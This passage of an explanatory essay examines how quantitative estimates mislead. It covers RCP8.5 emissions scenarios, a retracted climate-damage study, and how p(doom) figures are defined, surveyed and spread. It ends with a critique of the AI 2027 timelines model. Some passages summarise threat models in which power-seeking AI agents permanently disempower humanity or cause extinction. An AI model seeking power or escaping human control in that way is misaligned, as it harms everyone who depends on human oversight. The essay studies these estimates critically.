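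Close agreement in the early years is weak evidence about the end of the century, because cumulative totals diverge slowly. Suppose emissions stay flat in one pathway and grow by 1% a year in another. The second pathway's total is 8% larger after 15 years, 27% after 45 and 67% after 95. Schwalm and his co-authors could therefore be right about 2050 while Hausfather and Peters were right about 2100. An engineer designing a drain to last until 2045 could reasonably use RCP8.5, but one designing a sea wall for 2100 would need to know that the scenario's emissions are probably much too high by then.

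### The scenarios that replaced it

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, which will inform the next assessment by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. They dropped the 8.5 pathway, writing that emissions that high have become implausible because of falling renewable energy costs, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Many of the old low pathways no longer fit this decade's trends either.

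| New scenario | What its designers assume |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy and emissions are as high as is plausible |
| High-to-Low | As in High until the second half of the century, then rapid cuts to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | As in Medium until 2040, then a gradual decline to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Low | Warming probably stays below 2 °C |
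| Very Low | Warming is back to 1.5 °C by 2100 after exceeding it as little as is plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming is back to 1.5 °C by 2100 after exceeding it by more |

Preliminary central estimates of warming in 2100 range from about 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C above 1850–1900. In the forum post *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, MatthewDahlhausen (2026) gives about 2.9 °C for the Medium scenario and notes that the CMIP7 set no longer has a baseline, which should make it harder to call the highest scenario business as usual.

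Lower emissions don't rule out extreme warming, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, says warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 in the new High scenario (*CMIP7 scenarios explainer*). Studies of the effects of 4 °C of warming therefore remain useful, even if they assumed emissions that are now implausible.

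Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios. Other researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but these depend on subjective judgements that many in the field don't share. Van Vuuren and colleagues do define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible chance of occurring, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. The history of RCP8.5 is an argument for giving probabilities, because readers who had none treated the highest pathway as the expected one. However, the scenarios can't strictly be forecasts, because they all assume that climate change does no harm to the economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters most in the high scenarios, where the harm would be largest.

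The old scenarios will remain influential for some time. In the previous round, modellers spent 2015 to 2020 turning emissions data into finished climate runs, and researchers had to wait for those runs before starting many studies of the effects on people and ecosystems. The new runs were due to start in spring 2026, so many impact studies over the next few years will probably still use SSP5-8.5.

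### RCP8.5 in American politics

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5. The order calls RCP8.5 a worst case that depends on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than some estimates of recoverable reserves. It adds that scientists have warned against presenting the scenario as likely, a warning Hausfather and Peters had given. But it acknowledges that agencies used RCP8.5 to examine a "higher" warming scenario, which is a legitimate use. An accompanying White House fact sheet went further and accused agencies of relying on RCP8.5 to justify policies that hamper the energy industry.

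Even Roger Pielke Jr., who considers the scenario "implausibly extreme", thought the order mischaracterised it. In *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?* (2025), he wrote that the description fell short of the gold standard named in the order's title.

Trump returned to the subject on 16 May 2026, after the new scenarios came out, posting that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" (quoted in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). But RCP8.5 was a scenario, not a forecast, and the researchers who dropped it were working for the WCRP, not the IPCC. Yandell (2026) explains in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that the revision was scheduled and partly reflects the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels. A scenario without climate policy doesn't become wrong because governments adopt climate policies, although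 researchers had also questioned RCP8.5's plausibility on other grounds since at least 2017.

In August 2026, the administration proposed removing most references to RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a report that much of the government's climate planning relies on. *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) called this a serious mistake. The proposal would stop readers from mistaking the scenarios for forecasts, but it would also remove information about severe warming. Officials could instead keep the results and state beside them that such high emissions are now very unlikely.

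### A 19% loss of income

The damage study had a different fault. On 17 April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of PIK published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They wanted to know how much income the world would lose by mid-century whatever it did about future emissions. They collected economic data from more than 1,600 regions over 40 years, with about 20 regions per country on average, and estimated how the weather had affected growth. In simplified form, their regression was

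growth in a region in one year = effects of changes in climate that year and over the previous ten + the region's usual growth + error.

The researchers used five climate variables: average temperature, temperature variability, annual rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. Delayed effects matter because a hot year costs far more if it slows growth for several years than if its effect ends immediately. They then applied the estimated effects to simulations of the future climate.

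"The economic commitment of climate change" estimated that average income in 2049 would be 19% lower than without further climate change. Its "likely" range was 11% to 29%, with "likely" used in the IPCC's sense of at least a two-in-three chance. Incomes could still rise from today's level. If they would otherwise grow by 2% a year, they would be 67% higher after 26 years without the 19% loss and 36% higher with it.

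PIK put two figures in the headline of its press release, the 19% and damages of $38 trillion a year. In the text, it gave a range of $19 trillion to $59 trillion for the damages but no range for the 19%. It also described its focus on the next 26 years as a way to reduce the large uncertainties of long-term projections.

Retraction Watch (2025) counted 168 citations of the study and more than 300,000 accesses by December 2025. The Congressional Budget Office and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had cited it too, according to Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative blog.

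### How central banks used it

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors. It publishes climate scenarios that banks and their regulators use to assess risk. To estimate the harm in each scenario, its modellers need a damage function, which converts changes in climate into lost output. In November 2024, they replaced their old function with the one from the PIK study. The NGFS (2024) reported that estimated losses in 2050 had risen from 2–5% of global output to 7–15%, depending on the scenario.

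The NGFS justified choosing the function by its more recent data, wider set of climate variables and treatment of delayed effects. Narrow intervals were not the reason, since the NGFS overview warned of high uncertainty and charted the wide confidence interval. Familiarity may also have helped, because Wenz had co-written the paper behind the old function too. The case is therefore poor evidence that precision wins influence, although even that interval was too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty.

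### One country's data

On 6 August 2025, Nature published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang. They had repeated the analysis with one country removed from the data at a time, the Daily Herald reported. Most removals hardly changed the result. But removing Uzbekistan cut the estimated loss from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

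The data wrongly showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by about 90% in 2000. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 came from a different source than the later ones and had been converted at the wrong exchange rate. This mismatch created the apparent collapse.

One country among about 80 can have such a large effect because a standard regression minimises squared errors. If a typical region's growth differs from its usual rate by five percentage points in a given year, a false drop of 90 points counts as much as 324 ordinary observations. The regression then attributes part of that false drop to Uzbekistan's weather at the time.

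The authors had made their data public, so anyone could have run this check in April 2024. The critique appeared almost 16 months later, and by then the NGFS had been using the damage function for nine months.

### Regions that move together

A week later, Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, published a second critique in *Matters Arising* (Schötz, 2025). He argued that Kotz and his co-authors had treated neighbouring regions as if each provided independent evidence.

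Suppose a researcher wants to estimate average growth from 100 regions, and growth in each has a standard deviation of σ. If the regions are independent, the standard error of the average is σ/√100, or 0.1σ. But if they form ten groups of ten, and all regions in a group grow at the same rate, the researcher has only ten independent observations. The standard error is then σ/√10, or about 0.32σ. A researcher who ignored the grouping would report a standard error 3.2 times too small, and a supposed 95% interval would contain the true average only 46% of the time.

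Real regions resemble each other only partly. For groups of *m* regions with an average correlation of *ρ* between them, the true standard error of the average exceeds the naive one by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Schötz found that the regression's errors, the part of growth the model left unexplained, had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. With 20 regions per country, the factor is about 3.7.

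| Regions | Independent observations they are worth | True error compared with naive error | Coverage of a naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all independent | 100 | 1 | 95% |
| 100, in groups of 10 that move as one | 10 | 3.2 times | 46% |
| 1,600, in groups of 20 with correlation 0.65 | about 120 | 3.7 times | 41% |

The last row is only a rough guide to the PIK study, because the error in an estimated effect of weather also depends on how similar the weather is across each country. The study allowed for correlation between different years in the same region, but Schötz found almost none (0.03).

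When Schötz allowed for correlation within countries, the results were no longer statistically significant. The original study had found that losses under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but in the corrected analysis they remained indistinguishable through 2100. Average temperature, the study's most important variable, no longer had a significant effect on growth.

This type of mistake is easy to make. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) reviews papers that leading economics journals published in 2023 and finds that spatial correlation could affect a main result in 63 of 131 observational studies. Many economists adjust for it, so those 63 studies didn't necessarily get it wrong.

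### The revision and the retraction

Kotz and his co-authors accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data, added more controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives some of the new figures.

| Estimate for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of income | 19% | 17% |
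| Likely range | 11% to 29% | 6% to 31% |
| Annual damages | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damages compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |

The central estimate barely changed in the revision, although removing Uzbekistan from the data had cut the original estimate to 6%. PIK reports that the revised model is less sensitive to removing the country. Still, the gap between 6% and 17% shows that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of controls. Neither interval was designed to measure this structural uncertainty.

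Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved the problem. PIK's researchers had ignored correlation beyond 500 kilometres because they found very little, but Schötz argued that regions are correlated because they share an economy, not because they are close. The critique's data support this. Within a country, the average correlation was 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 for those further apart. For distant regions in different countries, it was close to zero. Because most distant pairs are in different countries, averaging by distance alone would make the correlation seem to fade as distance increases.

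The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that Nature considered the changes too large for a correction, and that the authors will submit a new version for peer review. According to the retraction notice, the probability that damages under high and low emissions would diverge by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. The result no longer meets the usual 95% standard for finding a difference.

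PIK maintains that damages outweigh the cost of cutting emissions. If a 17% loss is five times that cost, a 6% loss would be a little under twice the cost, so PIK's conclusion holds across the paper's likely range. That conclusion is much less secure if Schötz is right about the remaining correlations.

### What outlasted the correction

After the critiques appeared, the NGFS told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results", which was true of the central estimate but not of the range. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) advised users to keep the retraction in mind when applying the scenarios, and promised a new method by the end of 2026. It also stressed that its scenarios "are not forecasts". That is fair for the emissions pathways, but the damage function is an estimate of how the economy responds to the climate, and calling the whole exercise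 a scenario doesn't excuse an error in that estimate.

The NGFS had published no new long-term scenarios by late October 2026, almost two years after it adopted the damage function. The revised numbers have also spread without peer review. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of a report for investors, repeats the 17% loss (range 6% to 31%) and the higher NGFS losses that followed from the original study.

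Climate damage could still be large. A statistically insignificant result is compatible with no loss, but also with a very large one. Schötz begins the critique by stating that climate change poses substantial risks to the economy. Without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss by 2100 was still 23%. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* also uses past effects of weather to estimate future losses, and puts them at 10% of global output for 3 °C of warming, and up to 17% in poorer countries. The NGFS's estimates leave out tipping points and migration, which could make the losses larger, and long-term adaptation, which could make them smaller.

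## What published p(doom) figures measure

Other researchers could find the errors in the climate damage study because its authors had published their data. A p(doom) rarely comes with anything others can check. People often state one without defining the catastrophe, so comparing two people's figures may not show whether they agree.

### Outcome, time span and condition

People mean different things by "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Existential risks by this definition include extinction and a permanent dictatorship that everyone survives. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation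 or a loss of human control.

The choice of outcome can more than double a p(doom) figure. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time. A British newspaper's headline put his estimate of "doom" at 50%.

The time span an estimate covers matters just as much. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and another gives a 10% chance by 2100. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the first person's estimate would imply a 54% chance by 2100.

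Some figures also depend on a condition. Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the first three estimates in the table rest on different assumptions. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Next decade | None stated |
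| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | Someone creates superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | None stated | None stated |

Williams's 70% and Hubinger's 10% may reflect similar views of the risk. Someone who thought the risk was 70% without regulation and 5% with it, and who was 90% sure that governments would regulate, would put the overall risk at about 12%.

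The reasons behind a figure can matter more than its size. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. If listeners assume that everyone with a high p(doom) thinks catastrophe can't be prevented, they may give up on preventing one that they could have avoided.

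### Personal judgement

Most individual figures are personal judgements. In August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, told CNN that the risk was between 10% and 20%. He added that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

In 2024, Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he adjusted it to 10% to 20% to account for other experts' opinions. That is a reasonable way to form a belief, but it makes a list of experts' figures less independent than it seems. If everyone on the list has adjusted towards the others, their agreement comes partly from that adjustment.

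Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, put his p(doom) at about 20% in 2023. He mentioned a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI or its users would then turn those abilities against humanity on a large scale. Those two figures alone multiply to more than 25%, so he evidently used them only as a rough guide.

### Surveys of researchers

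Surveys collect many such judgements. For the usual benchmark, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three ways, each with a different group of respondents.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause it? | 5% | 16.2% |
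| Will they cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question describes a narrower event than the first, because people could also destroy themselves with AI they fully control. Its probability should therefore be lower, but the median is twice as high. Perhaps mentioning a loss of control made respondents think of a specific way disaster could happen. The 100-year limit hardly changed the answers.

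The choice of average makes an even bigger difference. For the first question, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. A journalist could accurately report from the first question that the typical researcher sees a one in 20 chance of disaster, or that the average estimate is about one in six.

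Critics also object to the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, argues that asking for probabilities hides respondents' uncertainty and the diversity of their views. Grace and colleagues themselves warned that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly.

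When researchers put the first question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the models' answer was about 10% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). This result does not independently support the human estimates, because language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of discussion of p(doom).

Not every survey on AI risk produces a probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could hold that opinion with a p(doom) of 2% or 50%.

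### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A structured tournament can show whether people still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI or another potential threat to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read and responded to another team's arguments.

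The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions about the next few years, but not on questions about 2100, so for those they rewarded participants who correctly predicted other participants' answers. This encourages careful thought about other people's reasoning, but it can't show whether the whole group is wrong. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

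| Group | Median chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% |

Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups. The AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', and individuals differed far more than the groups did. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The tournament's short-range forecasts can now be checked against outcomes, but its p(doom) forecasts cannot.

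The format of the answer can matter more than all of this discussion. In research the institute published in 2023, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower, roughly one in 15 million. Percentages probably lead people to choose whole numbers, while "1 in X" makes tiny probabilities easy to express. Anyone who compares the tournament with a survey therefore needs to know which answer format each one used.

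A newer exercise used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. MIT Sloan reports that 272 experts assessed each type of AI risk under two scenarios. According to a chart that Scribner reproduces, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if the world continued on its current path. That estimate is several times the tournament's figures and covers a much shorter period, but catastrophic harm includes many outcomes that humanity would survive.

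### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Another method is to split the argument for catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. In the best-known example, published in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
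| People can build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem attractive | 40% |
| Some agents that people deploy seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| These agents permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps in Carlsmith's estimate gives about 5%. Critics can say exactly which steps they dispute, which they can't do with a bare p(doom), but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Changing the two 40% steps to 60% would raise it to 12%. If all six steps had the same probability, the total would be 5% at 0.6 each, 26% at 0.8 and 53% at 0.9. Most people can't reliably tell 0.8 from 0.9 on such questions, yet the choice doubles the result. Carlsmith later raised his estimate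 to more than 10%.

The total also depends on the number of steps. Someone reluctant to go above 90% for any step will get 53% with six steps, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Critics argue that this biases the method towards low totals, because people don't raise their probabilities enough when they assume all the earlier steps have happened. The method also omits any route to catastrophe that bypasses one of the steps, such as a person using obedient AI to make a biological weapon.

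"Dissolving" AI Risk (2022) accounted for uncertainty in its inputs by using the whole spread of survey respondents' estimates for each step instead of a single probability. A computer repeatedly picked a value for each step at random and multiplied the values together. The risk was below 1% in about a third of the simulated worlds and above 35% in about 8%. The paper summarised the results with a geometric mean (calculated on the odds), which was 1.6%. The ordinary average was 9.65%.

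A simpler example shows why the two averages differ. Suppose a separate coin toss sets the probability of each of six steps at either 0.3 or 0.9. The average for each step is 0.6, so the average risk is 5%, the same as it would be without the uncertainty. A few very dangerous worlds account for most of that average. The median risk is only 2%, and about a third of the possible worlds have a risk below 1%.

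One objection is that anyone who has to act on a single probability should use the ordinary average. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of disaster is 25%, and someone who bet on disaster in many such situations would win about a quarter of the bets. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, which would lead her to refuse good bets. On this view, uncertainty about the inputs doesn't make the risk smaller. The argument's proponent weakly preferred the geometric mean but considered the choice less important than the spread, which suggests trying to find out what kind of world we live in.

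Correlation between the steps also affects the result. Someone who is pessimistic about whether engineers can make AI safe is probably also pessimistic about whether anyone can stop a dangerous system. If a single coin toss decided all six steps in the example, the average risk would be 27% instead of 5%. Multiplying steps can therefore give very different answers, depending on how the author handles uncertainties that nobody has measured.

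### How a figure spread in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI might wipe out humanity, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

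News organisations around the world covered the exchange. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios among them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, were among the critics who soon objected to the number itself. The table shows how five writers restated Hubinger's claim.

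| Writer | Probability | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Klainerman | Greater than 10% | Next decade |
| Gold | Greater than 10% | Next decade |
| SmarterArticles | Better than one in ten | Ten years |
| Scribner | "Non-zero chance" | Next decade |
| Shendruk | "One in ten", then "greater than 10%" | By 2030 |

Most of them kept the claim intact. Scribner's version is much weaker, since a one in a billion chance is also above zero. Wording the claim as "one in ten" turns a lower bound into an estimate.

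Shendruk quotes the post correctly but then moves the deadline to 2030. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a 10% chance by the start of 2030 would mean a 27% chance over the full ten years. The change may come from Coxon's post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, because "the end of the decade" is about 2030 while "the next decade" runs to 2036.

The outcome being estimated may also differ between figures. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That could lead to extinction, the outcome named in the headline, but in his 2023 estimates Christiano treated the deaths of most humans and an AI takeover as separate events.

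It is hard to tell how much the number helped the warning spread. Coxon's post gave no probability, yet it had 24.1 million views when Zeteo reproduced it. People may have paid attention mainly because employees of a leading AI company said their own industry could kill everyone. Other researchers gave similar figures, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

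### Polls after the episode

In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults conducted from 13 to 15 September, 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). About half thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

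Other polls from that autumn also found concern, though each asked about something different:

- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll on the pace of development, in which eight in ten also wanted AI to remain under human control.

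These polls can't show whether Hubinger's figure changed anyone's mind. In October 2025, 53% of Americans had already told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. The 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in September 2026 answered a different question, and someone can see a moderate risk of an event without thinking it likely. The 17% who called destruction almost certain weren't repeating Hubinger's number, since "over 10%" is far from almost certain.

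### An evening at Harvard

Testing whether an argument changes people's estimates requires asking the same people before and after they hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a survey from a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience.

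About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The question was adapted from Grace and colleagues' but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change sound larger than it was. With 89 answers, the median is the 45th in order, so it jumps by 20 points as soon as that answer crosses 60%. Only 35 people changed their answers, 29 upwards and six downwards. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

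The audience was also unusual, because people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the AI researchers' median, although the added assumption may account for part of the difference. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Nobody tested whether the changes lasted.

A p(doom) can depend heavily on which arguments someone has heard recently, and from whom. After an hour of discussion, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers should update more because the arguments are new to them, so this doesn't mean that the audience was gullible. But the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates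 also rose, from 17% to 28%, even though the event they discussed has never happened.

### Whether round figures are falsely precise

Critics often accuse people like Hubinger of false precision. Shendruk calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign", and Gold argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare their beliefs, but thinks researchers can warn the public without them.

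The figure "over 10%" is imprecise, since it rules out only the lowest tenth of the scale, and the round number suggests a rough estimate. Christiano has said that he might give 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99% is a better example of false precision, because it implies that he can distinguish a one in 10,000 chance of survival from one in 1,000. The tournament's median of 4.75% can also mislead if someone quotes it without explaining that the guesses varied widely.

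Lower bounds have a different weakness. Someone who says "over 10%" might believe 11% or 90%, but listeners assume that a person who believed 90% would say so, and they treat the bound as roughly the estimate. Hubinger and Nanda may have chosen 10% because a 10% risk is already far too high, in which case their estimates hardly matter to their argument. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* makes the same point about a 5% chance of killing everyone.

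The main problem is that listeners mistake a personal judgement for a measurement. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but his job title may have made the number sound like a finding from his research. The number also looks the same as a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain, and listeners are used to percentages from people who have made thousands of forecasts and seen how they turned out.

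## Numerical models of AI progress and AI harm

Some forecasters publish a model of AI progress instead of just a probability. Others can then rerun the code, change an assumption and look for mistakes. But there is so little data on the path to advanced AI that modellers have to choose many of the inputs by judgement, and a reader who sees only the final curve may mistake these guesses for measurements.

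### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which an American company automates AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The scenario reached readers well outside the field. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

A separate forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supports the scenario's dates. It estimates when a leading AI company will first have a "superhuman coder". Under its definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no war, pandemic, deliberate slowdown or major supply problem.

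Their simpler method extends a trend in the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The model has four main inputs:

- **Starting point:** 15 minutes at 80% reliability, the figure for the best public model in March 2025.
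- **Horizon a superhuman coder needs:** ten years for Lifland (80% interval one month to 1,200 years) and six weeks for Jurkovic (16 hours to two working years).
- **Time the horizon takes to double:** 4.5 months at first (2.5 to 9 months).
- **Shape of growth:** Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take equally long, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

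A computer draws values from these ranges many times and records when the horizon is long enough, after adjusting for cost, speed and AI's own help with research. The second method starts from the predicted date when AI will match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to overcome each remaining weakness, such as difficulty working without feedback. The two forecasters and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also gave overall estimates that allowed for factors outside the models.

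| Forecast | Median year (80% interval), April 2025 | After revision in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2029 (2026 to 2052) |
| Lifland, RE-Bench | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to 2095) |
| Lifland, overall | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | |
| Jurkovic, overall | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | |
| FutureSearch, overall | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) | |

Most of these intervals span decades, so the forecast is not obviously too narrow. The year in the scenario's title is earlier than all three overall medians. Lifland and Jurkovic justify it as one of the most likely single years, and a distribution with a long tail can peak in 2027 and have its median in 2030. But someone who knows only the title will probably take 2027 for the expected date. AI 2027 is therefore a better example of people reading a scenario as a forecast than of a precise estimate winning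 influence.

### How little the data constrained the result

In mid-2025, the writer titotal went through the timelines model part by part. One of the main objections concerned the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time, then *n* doublings take

10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* is. With *T* at 4.5 months, the AI reaches every horizon, even a million years, within 45 months, or by the end of 2028, so the forecast hardly depends on what AI could do in 2025. The table shows how long an AI would take to reach a horizon of ten working years, leaving out the model's other adjustments.

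| Horizon at the start | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 145 months | 43 months |

Making the starting horizon 60,000 times shorter delays the result by six years on the ordinary curve but by less than seven months on the accelerating one. Lifland and Jurkovic took acceleration seriously for two reasons. Horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019, though they noted that the recent trend rested on few data points. They also thought that a person who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill to manage a two-month one. Both are reasons to consider an accelerating curve, but neither establishes the rate of 10% per doubling, and the April model attached no uncertainty to that rate.

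The second method also relied on judgement. A curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026, but its plotted 80% interval covered only uncertainty about the highest possible score. Lifland and Jurkovic warned that this interval did not represent their real uncertainty, and used their own ranges instead. They had even less evidence for estimating how much progress AI would need to overcome its remaining weaknesses. Jurkovic's central guesses for these add up to about 33 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and FutureSearch's to about 75.

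Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear passages, and paid a $500 bounty for them. They also accepted that they could have given the accelerating curve more prominence, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Most of the criticism does not undermine that conclusion, which is modest enough that a forecaster could reach it without the model. The criticism is more damaging to any claim that the model had derived the date from data. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

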